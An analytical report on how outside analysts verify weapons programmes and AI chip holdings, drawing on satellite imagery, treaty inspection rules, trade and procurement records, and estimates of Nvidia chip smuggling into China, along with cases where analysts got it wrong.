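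In a second version, Israel was the source. Porter's *The Vanishing Laptop Scoop* (2008) collects the evidence for this. Senior Israeli intelligence officials told two authors in 2006 that Israel had known about Natanz for a year before the press conference. An adviser to the Iranian monarchists, who are rivals of the exile group, told The New Yorker that the information came from "a friendly government" that did not want to be the public source, and smiled when the reporter asked whether he meant Israel. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* says Israel is widely believed to have been the source. The exiles claim to have their own informants in Iran, but Middle East Forum's opinion piece *Iran’s Mojahedin-e Khalq Organization Is Now Irrelevant. Will It Disband?* dismisses this and treats the group as a channel for other people's intelligence.

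The evidence that some governments knew about Natanz before August 2002 is fairly good, even though intelligence officials have an obvious reason to deny that a press conference surprised them. The evidence that one of those governments gave the exiles their information is much weaker, consisting of a smile, some anonymous officials with credit to gain, and an inference from the timing. The group's mistake about the purpose of Natanz could have come from a garbled leak, as Lewis thinks, or from an informant who had seen the building site but not the plans.

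If Hibbs was right, ElBaradei already had the coordinates when he asked Iran about the media reports, and the press conference let him raise the matter without revealing that the United States had tipped him off. Officials may use published findings this way more often than the records show.

Whoever supplied the location, the satellite picture let people check it without trusting the exiles. They needed that check because the group's later record was poor. Kerr notes that inspectors visited three places in an industrial complex at Kolahdouz, in western Tehran, which the exiles had named as a secret nuclear site. The inspectors saw no work they could link directly to enrichment, and their samples showed no sign of nuclear material. An IAEA official told him in 2005 that none of the group's reports since Natanz had produced conclusive evidence.

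### Who may ask for an inspection

Outside analysts cannot demand an inspection under any of the main treaties, but some treaties make it much easier than others for someone else to act on the analysts' findings.

The IAEA has the most freedom because its own staff can raise a question. Under the Additional Protocol, they may seek access to a place to resolve a doubt about whether a declaration is correct and complete. The protocol does not restrict the source of the doubt, so it can be a newspaper story or a published image. Since the early 2000s the agency has had its own unit for analyzing commercial imagery, which can buy the same image and check it. Staff must normally let the state explain before they request access, and must always do so before they draw a conclusion. They can also choose any location in the country for environmental samples. If the state cannot provide access, it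 must try to satisfy them at a nearby location or by other means, which leaves some room for evasion. Where the protocol is not in force, as in Iran in early 2003, the agency must rely on persuasion or on a special inspection of the kind that North Korea refused.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state may demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, but the inspectorate in The Hague cannot start one itself. The requesting state has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which could presumably include an outside analyst's pictures. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it.

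On paper this is the most powerful of the three tools, but no state used it in the convention's first 25 years, although governments accused one another of violations several times. An outsider could have excellent evidence of an undeclared chemical plant and still get no inspection, because no government wants the quarrel or the risk that inspectors find nothing.

The nuclear test ban treaty has the strictest rules on evidence. A member's request for an inspection must rest on data from the treaty's own network of seismic and other sensors, information from national technical means, or both. The treaty doesn't mention commercial images or private analysts. A government could probably buy an image and submit it as part of its own technical means, but nobody has tested that reading because the treaty has never entered into force. An inspection also needs affirmative votes from at least 30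 of the council's 51 members, so 22 can block it by not voting.

| | IAEA, with the Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban treaty (not in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start an inspection | The agency's staff | A member state | A member state |
| What evidence counts | Any relevant information, including open sources | Whatever the requesting state submits about its concern | The treaty's sensors and national technical means |
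| Default if the council does nothing | The agency can go ahead | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Whom an outside analyst must persuade | The agency's staff | One government | One government, and through it 30 council members |

An analyst may persuade the IAEA's staff and never find out, since the agency does not have to answer tips or explain what it did with them. Ashdown notes that people who publish open-source findings lose practically all control over how others use them, whereas an intelligence agency chooses who sees a report. A government can quote a finding selectively, wait for a better moment to raise it, or use it to justify something the analyst opposes. Any agreement on AI chips would have to settle who can act on such findings.

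### Strategic Command and the silos

A government can also back a public finding without taking it to an official body. In the summer of 2021, after the Federation of American Scientists reported a Chinese missile silo field near Hami, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for America's nuclear weapons, posted a link to the New York Times report on it and, in Good Authority's words, "all but confirmed" the finding. The command also told journalists it believed the Chinese sites were missile silos, although some Chinese media had claimed they were wind farms.

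On 12 August its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, went further. He said of the analysts' work, "I usually have to pay someone to do that," according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*, and suggested that anyone who enjoyed looking at satellite pictures of China should keep doing so. It sounded like a hint that there was more to find. The China Aerospace Studies Institute published its discovery of the third field the same day, using pictures from Sentinel-2, a European government satellite.

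Strategic Command released no pictures of its own, though its satellites had probably seen the silos well before the analysts did. Good Authority suggests that the government kept quiet to protect its sources, or to avoid pressure at home for a tougher line on China. Once the finding was public, the command could confirm it without revealing anything about its satellites. This is close to what Paine proposed in 1969, except that private companies now supply the open pictures.

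Strategic Command's endorsement carried some weight because it was in a position to know and would have looked foolish if the silos had turned out to be turbines. But readers could not tell whether it had checked the finding against secret pictures or had simply read the same article. It also had a stake in the answer, since the Pentagon was using China's build-up to argue for expensive new American weapons. The War Zone found it odd that the Pentagon left the work to think tanks when it could have declassified its own pictures, as it had done for Russian-supplied fighter jets in Libya.

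The route has an obvious weakness for arms control, because the powerful government that backed the Hami and Yumen findings was the United States, China's main rival.

### After New START

Since New START expired in February 2026, no treaty has obliged the United States and Russia to account to each other for their strategic weapons. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, required both to exchange data twice a year and notify each other of changes, and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Only the two governments could raise doubts, in a private commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that national technical means supplied most of the information for checking such treaties, and that inspectors confirmed what the other side had reported.

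Much of this had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped with the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. When the treaty expired, its limits ended, as did each side's promise not to interfere with the other's satellites. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not bring back inspections or data exchanges.

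Analysts can still count silos, submarines and bombers in satellite images, but the images don't show how many warheads each missile carries. New START's inspectors could check that on missiles they chose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* warns that either the United States or Russia could now add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles. Outside analysts have also lost the warhead totals that the two governments used to publish. In September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Nobody outside government could verify that figure, but analysts could compare it with the launchers they had counted.

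There is little sign of a replacement. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, meaningful steps towards disarmament have stalled and states have reversed some of them. The center also worries that the next generation of negotiators will know less about verification when they are needed.

One response is to design checks that don't require an inspector to be present. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose "cooperative technical means", in which states help each other observe with remote sensors. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, discuss demonstrative verification, a related idea that does not depend on a treaty.

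The basic method was already part of START, the 1991 treaty that New START later replaced. Up to seven times a year, either side could ask for a display at one of the other's bases for mobile missiles. Within 12 hours, the host had to open the garage roofs and park the launchers in the open, where the other side could count them by satellite.

The same approach might work for the question that pictures of the Chinese silo fields have left open. Suppose China declared 320 silos and said that 220 were empty, but had put missiles in 20 of those 220. A treaty partner could pick some of the 220 at random and ask China to open the hatches while a satellite passed over. Checking 10 silos would give about a 62% chance of finding at least one hidden missile, and checking 20 would give about an 86% chance. These odds assume that crews couldn't remove a missile between the request and the satellite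 pass, so the notice would have to be short and someone would have to watch the silos in the meantime.

If the two governments announced the time and place of each display, outside analysts could check the result with their own pictures, provided the supplier would sell them. But a treaty partner can ask for a hatch to be opened only at a silo it knows about.

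## What trade and procurement records add

Satellite images can show large objects in open country, but not chips or the contents of crates delivered to a warehouse. Buying and shipping goods creates records, and outside analysts can often obtain some of them. Because AI chips are kept indoors and are easy to move, these records are the main public evidence of how many a country has received.

### The papers behind a shipment

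When goods cross a border, the importer or its agent files a customs entry listing the parties, value, weight and tariff code. Nearly every country uses the same first six digits for these codes, so an analyst can compare one country's trade figures with another's. Most governments publish only totals, but a few release individual entries, which data companies clean up and sell. The carrier issues a bill of lading, a receipt listing the sender, receiver and cargo. Ships broadcast their positions by radio, so an analyst can check whether a vessel called at the port on the bill.

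Other records help identify the people involved. Company registries list directors, shareholders and addresses, and firms that look unrelated sometimes share them. Public tenders describe what a university or an army unit wants to buy, and award notices name the supplier.

Traders fill in these forms to clear customs, and borrowers fill them in to get loans. Hardly any of them are thinking about arms inspectors, so they may write down things that their government would prefer to keep secret. They may also lie, usually about the contents or the value.

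### A server rack in Shanghai

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it refuses most applications. In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters started from a loan and traced one forbidden machine from its user back to its maker.

Shanghai Innovation Bank, a Chinese lender, filed documents with regulators about a loan of 96 million yuan, roughly $14 million. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, the borrower, Shanghai Shuoyao, pledged equipment in a Shanghai data center as collateral, and the documents included a serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, and it matched a GB300 NVL72 built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said that such racks were too big to smuggle. Each is the size of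 a very large fridge, holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kg.

Gigabyte would not tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack. Three days after the story appeared, it said at a press conference that the serial numbers matched equipment it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025 (Hospodářské noviny, *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*). It said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* adds that the rack was a sample unit, that Gigabyte claimed it had the required export licenses, and that the buyer had signed a contract forbidding resale.

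The public record traces the rack from a factory to an unnamed Malaysian buyer, but doesn't show how it then reached Shanghai. The buyer may have been a front company or may have sold the rack to one.

Shuoyao says it is one of the service providers for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States is investigating over suspected chip smuggling. But Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted hardware to the site, and Gigabyte said its customer was not among the Southeast Asian firms, including Megaspeed, that Washington had just blacklisted. Company registries and business ties help analysts identify suspects, but analysts can easily mistake a connection between two companies for proof that goods passed between them.

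Shanghai Kezhan, a second company at the site, disclosed 32 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips but gave no serial numbers that anyone could trace. International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that in May 2025 Kezhan received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia described as "storage chassis", which would normally mean cases for disk drives. Without serial numbers, nothing in the published records connects that shipment to the 32 servers. Still, $11 million for 32 servers would be about $340,000 each, a believable smuggler's price for an eight-chip server. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to the research institute's chip sales figures, puts servers with the slightly older H100 at about $35,000 per chip, or $280,000 for eight.

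The loan filings cover only what the owners pledged as collateral. Local media say the site was designed for up to 800,000 servers, and nobody outside knows what most of it contains.

### How trade records mislead

Tariff codes are too broad to isolate AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231, for processors and controllers, as a stand-in for them and finds $304 billion of imports worldwide in 2023. Nvidia, by far the largest seller, took in about $39 billion from AI computing hardware in roughly the same year, so most of the trade under that code must be in other products. Servers are also hard to isolate, because they share a four-digit heading with laptops.

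A sudden jump in exports can be informative even under a broad customs code. In March 2023 Taiwan exported $3.4 million of computer systems to Malaysia. Two years later the monthly figure was $1.87 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, an increase too large for laptops to explain. But Malaysia was building data centers, so analysts can't tell from the surge whether the machines stayed there or went on to China. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips for this reason.

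Goods often pass through a third country, a practice called transshipment, which hides their destination from anyone who looks only at the first leg. Individual entries in trade records can reveal the second leg. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments of restricted Nvidia chips worth $642,060 bound for two Chinese companies. One route went through a Vietnamese firm, Etron Vietnam, to Suzhou Etron Technologies in China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counted 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, including only those for which someone had put the chip's name on the form. Together they were worth $13.4 million, which would buy perhaps 500 H100s.

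Analysts can also compare mirror statistics, which are two countries' records of the same trade. One country's export should appear as another's import, so a large mismatch may point to false paperwork. Epoch AI reported such a mismatch in September 2026 and summarized it in *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch called the pattern "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, and the data support little more than that. Mirror figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made and exporting countries where they were headed, so a server shipped from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong can produce a mismatch. But a gap of more than six to one is hard to explain entirely that way.

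The smuggled servers probably appeared in Chinese records because reselling them is legal in China. The exporter had to deceive customs, but the importer had little reason to. If China accepted a limit on its own chips, importers would also have a reason to lie, and the Chinese government might help them.

Tenders have a different weakness, because they record what a buyer wants, which it may never get. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, from investment approvals, tenders and company filings, that Chinese firms planned to install about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centers, mostly in Xinjiang. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 70% were planned for a single compound in Yiwu County. But people who knew the black market doubted that any network could smuggle that many chips, and US officials thought only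 about 25,000 had reached China, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025).

### What China has closed

A state can also stop publishing. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor 2024) describes how China has done this. Victor, a former senior China analyst at the Pentagon, interviewed specialists inside and outside government. In 2023 foreign subscribers lost some or all of their access to China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the main archive of Chinese journals, theses and statistical yearbooks. Some access returned in 2024, but certain journals related to national security stayed closed. China also limited some foreign access to Wind, a Shanghai database that compiles company registry information, and Chinese sources supplied less data to the global ship-tracking platforms. Since 2021 Chinese courts have published only a fraction of their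 rulings online.

People who collect such information inside China have faced pressure as well. In 2023 Chinese police questioned staff at an American consulting firm and detained staff at an American firm that does background checks on companies.

Chip counts may therefore be low because a data source is closed. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because of this opacity, and they leave China out of their chart of planned AI clusters.

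But the closure is far from complete. Chinese institutions still publish tenders that name chips they are not supposed to be able to buy. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and finds that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. A state telecommunications institute, for example, awarded a contract for four A100s, a model barred from China since 2022. The report's examples also include a request from Shanghai Maritime University for which no supplier had yet won the contract, so readers should check each item's status before counting it as a purchase.

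Military buyers appear in the records too. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, traces a network of 374 companies through more than 3,800 military and government procurement records. According to Tom's Hardware, the New York Times found about 500 instances in such records of military units trying to get Nvidia hardware. Those records go back to 2019, three years before the controls on chips, so some of the purchases may have been legal.

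Researchers' own papers can also be evidence. In July 2025, according to Business Today, scientists at Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company under American sanctions, wrote that they had trained an image-analysis model on 16 Nvidia A800s. Nvidia had designed that chip to comply with the export rules of the time and could sell it in China until October 2023, so the paper shows who had the chips but not that anyone broke the law.

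These records are strong evidence that particular institutions sought or bought particular chips. They are nearly useless for estimating the national total, because fifty-six chips are few enough to fit in seven ordinary servers.

### How many chips there are

Estimates of the total number of AI chips start with the companies that sell them. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, using what executives tell investors, then divides each share by that model's estimated price to estimate how many were sold.

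Estimates of chip numbers from revenue depend heavily on the assumed price. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation, which consists mainly of the H100 and H200. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Huang later said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model had produced 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which was slightly high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell. That is quite good for an outside estimate, though Nvidia is the company outsiders know most about.

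To add up different chip models, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak performance of one H100. Companies worldwide had bought more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% ranges that span about a factor of two for most of the underlying figures.

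Epoch also uses company disclosures, analysts' reports and news of large purchases to estimate who owns the chips. It attributes 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In another project, released in October 2026, Epoch used customs records to divide the chips by country. It found that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

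These totals are too rough for anyone to find smuggled chips by subtraction. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch corrected an error in April 2026 that had inflated its ownership total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The error was larger than Epoch's central estimate of all the computing capacity ever smuggled into China.

### How many were smuggled into China

Estimates of smuggling therefore rely on reports of the trade itself. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced the first of the main estimates for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their range for 2024 was 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025), with a central figure of about 140,000. They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese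 online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. CNAS (2025) reports that the sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but calls this data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several sellers could easily have advertised the same chips.

Aqib Zakaria then extended the CNAS figure through 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate. It estimates the total in two ways and combines the results.

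One way to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China is to add up the alleged cases, discount them for claims that may be false, and scale up for smuggling that nobody caught. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody knows what share of smuggling gets caught, so Epoch drew on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud to guess 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. The result depends heavily on this guess. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. Total smuggling would be about 190,000 if those cases were 80% of it, but 1.5 million if they were 10%. Varying this share alone covers almost all of Epoch's published range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million.

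The other way follows CNAS in counting sellers. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ends 1.8 million, although both extremes are unlikely.

| Estimate | Period | Basis | Central figure and 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | Sellers multiplied by sales per seller | About 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000, as Epoch reports it) |
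| US officials, reported July 2025 | Not stated | Not published | About 25,000 chips, no range |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | CNAS figure projected forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | Alleged cases blended with the seller model | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 2024–25 | Mismatch in Chinese and Malaysian customs data | More than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia, no range |

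Epoch dates the ChinaTalk estimate to April 2025, which is probably a slip, since it covers the whole of that year.

The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch estimates overlap, but this is weak evidence that they are right because they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and half of Epoch's method uses CNAS's assumptions about sellers. The customs mismatch is more useful because it comes from different data. At the ratio of chips to dollars in the largest known case, the $3.2 billion mismatch would buy about 100,000 chips. This suggests that the lowest estimates are too low, though some of those chips are probably already counted in the alleged cases.

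### What prosecutors and Nvidia have confirmed

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total, and no court had ruled on either when Epoch published. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch counts this as about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, which is roughly 16,000 chips at the same ratio. If that is true, two months of one scheme supplied well over half of the 25,000 chips that US officials believed had reached China in total.

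The other case is Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia's inspections of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Epoch says the missing 50,000 may have been smuggled, but allows that possibly none were. The American government blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, citing a significant risk that it was involved in diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang told senators in December that Nvidia had found no proof against the company but was still investigating, and the Justice Department is investigating too.

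Much less chip smuggling has been proven than alleged. Epoch's list includes a plea deal in a case where 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. That figure is solid, but it is a tiny part of any estimate of the total smuggled.

Nvidia has also changed its position. In May 2025 its CEO, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it" (Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to keep denying it, so the admission is good evidence that smuggling happens. Huang did not say how many chips were involved.

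### Where the chips are now

With all these records, an analyst can estimate how many chips probably entered a country, to within a factor of two or three for smuggled chips. The records rarely show where the chips are today. Epoch AI's sales figures count chips that are ready to install but may not yet be running in a data center, and its *AI Chip Owners* does not cover physical location. A customs entry records a single border crossing. Gigabyte's records placed its rack with a customer in Malaysia, but a year later the rack was in Shanghai.

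Legal sales should leave better records, because an exporter has to tell the licensing authority who the buyer is. A January 2026 rule lets American companies apply to sell China chips up to the level of the H200, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit the sale of up to a million chips. Records of these sales would improve the count of chips China has received, which anyone checking a Chinese declaration would need, but a license doesn't stop the buyer from moving the chips afterwards.

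Companies sometimes use chips located in another country. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes how INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data center in Jakarta. Indonesian import records could be accurate about those chips and still give no sign that a Chinese company was using them. The chips would count as Indonesian under an agreement that limited chips by location. If an agreement instead limited computing by user, checking compliance would require rental contracts, which customs offices don't collect.

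## Where outside analysts have been wrong

In 2011 Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor and former Pentagon official, suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. The Federation of American Scientists put the number at about 240. Karber's group gathered a lot of material but drew the wrong conclusions from it. According to The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets*, his students spent three years translating hundreds of documents and combing through satellite images.

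### 3,000 warheads

Much of the material concerned the thousands of miles of tunnels in which the Chinese military hides its missiles. Karber asked why China would need so many tunnels for only about 300 warheads. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2011) answered that a government as afraid of attack as China's might well dig 3,000 miles of tunnel to protect a small force. Zhang made much the same argument in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*.

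The amount of bomb material China had made was a better guide to the size of its arsenal. Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would take 9 to 12 tons of plutonium, or 3 to 4 kg each. China had roughly 1.8 tons, enough for 450 to 600 warheads. Its highly enriched uranium would have been enough for perhaps 1,060, but he assumed that each warhead needs both materials, so the plutonium set the limit. Karber's figure of 3,000 was at least five times too high, even if China had put all of its plutonium into weapons.

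Karber presented the warhead numbers as Chinese statements, citing posts by Chinese bloggers, but they apparently came from an American's estimate published 25 years earlier. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, went to Hong Kong to find the bloggers' source. *The Sources of Karber's Sources* (Kulacki, 2011) traces the numbers to a 1995 article in a Hong Kong magazine known for political gossip. That article closely resembled one that Bradley Hahn, an American naval officer, had published in a British journal in 1986. Hahn divided the Chinese arsenal into 44% bombs, 34% strategic missiles, 20% tactical missiles and 2% mines. The magazine's percentages were 40, 34, 25 and 1.

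The study also misidentified a valley near Kunming, in southern China, as a base for DF-31 missiles, apparently because of a post on a Chinese web forum. Kristensen laid an image of a DF-31 launcher over a satellite picture of the site and found that the roads and supposed tunnel entrances were too narrow for it. He thought the site looked more like a munitions depot.

Kulacki (2011) reported in *Prof. Karber Adjusts His Report on China's Nuclear Arsenal* that Karber changed his main graph in December 2011 to show annual production instead of total warheads. In *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), Jeffrey Lewis complained that the new numbers came from the same bad source. He also reported that the Washington Post, which had run a long story about the students, would not print a letter from him or from Kulacki.

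Karber's critics were right about the arsenal China had in 2011, but one of them, Kristensen, also wrote that no vast expansion was in sight. About a decade later, China was building hundreds of silos.

### A vault door in Tehran

On 24 February 2015 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group that had made the Natanz nuclear site public, claimed that Iran had been enriching uranium since 2008 deep under a site in the suburbs of Tehran (Washington Times, 2015). The group called the site Lavizan-3 and offered as evidence a satellite image and a photograph of a heavy door, supposedly lined with lead to keep radiation in.

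The supposed Lavizan-3 site belonged to a company that makes passports and identity cards. Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, checked it for signs that an underground enrichment plant could hardly avoid. He found no electrical substation or high-tension line to power the centrifuges. Warm air from the plant's ventilation should have melted some of the snow in winter, but the pictures showed no melted patches. Builders usually make a large underground hall by digging a pit and covering it over, as Iran did at Natanz, but the ground looked untouched since 2004. Baxter also noted that no picture in ten years showed a vehicle on the grounds. This is weaker evidence, because he had only a dozen or so pictures, which could easily have missed every delivery.

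A door meant to block radiation also made no sense, because uranium mostly gives off alpha particles, which a few sheets of paper can stop. Lewis writes in *Applying New Tools to Nonproliferation* that outside analysts soon found the same photograph on the website of an Iranian company that makes doors for bank vaults.

Lewis then found a man who had been inside the site, a contributor to OpenStreetMap, which is a map that volunteers build from their own GPS tracks. The man had uploaded his trips to the site in 2014. He told Lewis that it made identity documents and that foreign contractors visited regularly. According to NTI, Iran had also taken two international delegations there, in 2011 and 2013. The visitors' accounts and the undisturbed ground together make a strong case against a hidden basement, although visitors might not notice a well-hidden one. The American government said it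 did not believe the exiles.

### Real bases, wrong accusation

In November 2018 Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, described a North Korean short-range missile base at Sakkanmol, one of 13 "undeclared" bases the project had located. The New York Times put the report on its front page and wrote that the images suggested "a great deception", because North Korea had offered to dismantle a major launch site while improving more than a dozen others.

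The bases were real, but North Korea had not promised to give them up or list them. 38 North's *The New York Times' Misleading Story on North Korean Missiles* (2018) pointed out that no agreement restricted the bases and that American intelligence had watched them for years. The CSIS analysts had seen "only minor infrastructure changes" at Sakkanmol since Kim Jong Un came to power in 2011. The Hill reported that a spokesman for South Korea's president also rejected the word "deception" and that the Times stood by its story.

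The newspaper was responsible for most of the exaggeration, but the analysts invited some of it by calling the bases undeclared, which suggested that North Korea had a duty to declare them. Beyond Parallel's *Undeclared North Korea* said the bases would presumably have to be declared in a final disarmament deal, but no such deal existed. Even when analysts are right about a site, their finding can be used to support a false accusation if nobody checks what the state had agreed to.

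### A film set at Sanjarian

In June 2021 Fox News reported that satellite images showed Iran camouflaging something near Sanjarian, where it had tested nuclear weapon components in 2002 and 2003. The Intel Lab, a research firm, had analyzed the images with help from a consultant to the Institute for Science and International Security, which published the first pictures of Natanz. The images showed a covered excavation, vehicles and, later, zigzag trenches, all 100 meters from the old weapons site, across a dry riverbed.

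The supposed camouflage at Sanjarian was the set of an Iranian television series. An official at Iran's mission to the United Nations pointed this out within days, and on 14 June the institute published a correction, *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?* In it, Albright and Burkhard (2021) conceded that the claim about camouflage was wrong and that the institute had not vetted it as well as it should have. They also wondered, without evidence, whether the filming was itself a cover-up, and spent much of the page attacking the Iranian government, but their argument that the old site deserved an inspection was fair.

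### Why the mistakes happen

Karber's students and the Sanjarian analysts already had reason to suspect the sites they were examining, so they read ambiguous structures as confirmation. Pictures often show what a structure is but not what it is for. A silo, for example, may be empty.

North Korea's Kangson site shows how hard it can be to infer a building's purpose from its appearance. In 2018 researchers identified the site as a secret enrichment plant, partly because it had a large hall, a perimeter wall and a monument. *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (38 North, 2020) argued that it was more likely a workshop for centrifuge parts. The paper noted that many important North Korean institutions have fences and monuments. The hall could hold 5,000 to 6,000 centrifuges, but the site seemed to lack the air conditioning they need. Governments watching the site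 had also not reported any deliveries of uranium gas, though a plant of that size should have had 40 to 60 a year.

This careful rebuttal was probably wrong. In September 2024 North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un in a hall full of centrifuges. That November the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that the photographs were consistent with Kangson's main building. The first analysts now appear to have been right about the plant, although a wall and a monument were weak evidence for it.

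Kangson had meanwhile influenced the identification of another site, at Wollo-ri. *Wollo-ri Nuclear Facility*, by Dill, Laboon and colleagues, explains that Kangson's surprising closeness to Pyongyang made the team rethink what they knew about North Korean nuclear sites. In July 2020 they identified the Wollo-ri site, also near the capital, as a suspected warhead factory. Lewis, a member of the team, told CNN (2020) that it had "all the signatures of a North Korean nuclear facility", and listed a security perimeter, housing, monuments and an underground facility. Sixteen days later *Wollo-ri* (2020), a counter-analysis on a blog about North Korea, concluded that public information could not establish what the site was for. NK News' *Wollo-ri* listed the competing explanations, which were warhead storage, manufacturing and a military academy.

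CNN reported the Wollo-ri story before the analysts published their own report, so its audience heard the conclusion before other specialists could examine the reasoning. Analysts benefit from working with news organizations, which can pay for pictures and bring readers, but news organizations want to publish first. *Feeling the Burden* (Loehrke, al-Kaisy and colleagues, 2021) describes one person who posted to Twitter in the heat of the moment and later worried about having endangered someone.

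Tips cause a different problem, because the source chooses which site to name and when. The exiles announced Lavizan-3, which they said was a secret site, as Iran and six world powers neared the end of negotiations. In May 2025 they announced another, the "Rainbow Site", shortly before talks between Iran and the United States were to resume. Iran's foreign minister wrote that such pictures appeared "like clockwork", according to Iran International's *Iran calls report on alleged secret nuclear weapons site politically motivated* (2025). Suspicious timing is a reason to look for evidence that did not come from the group, but it doesn't make a claim false. The same group had been right about where Natanz was.

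### When most alarms are false

Even a good method produces mostly false alarms when weapons sites are rare. Suppose an analyst screens 1,000 candidate sites, 10 of which are real weapons sites, using a method that flags 90% of the real sites and 5% of the others. She will flag 9 real sites and about 50 others, so only about 15% of the sites she flags are real. If the same 10 sites were among 10,000 candidates, less than 2% of the flagged sites would be real.

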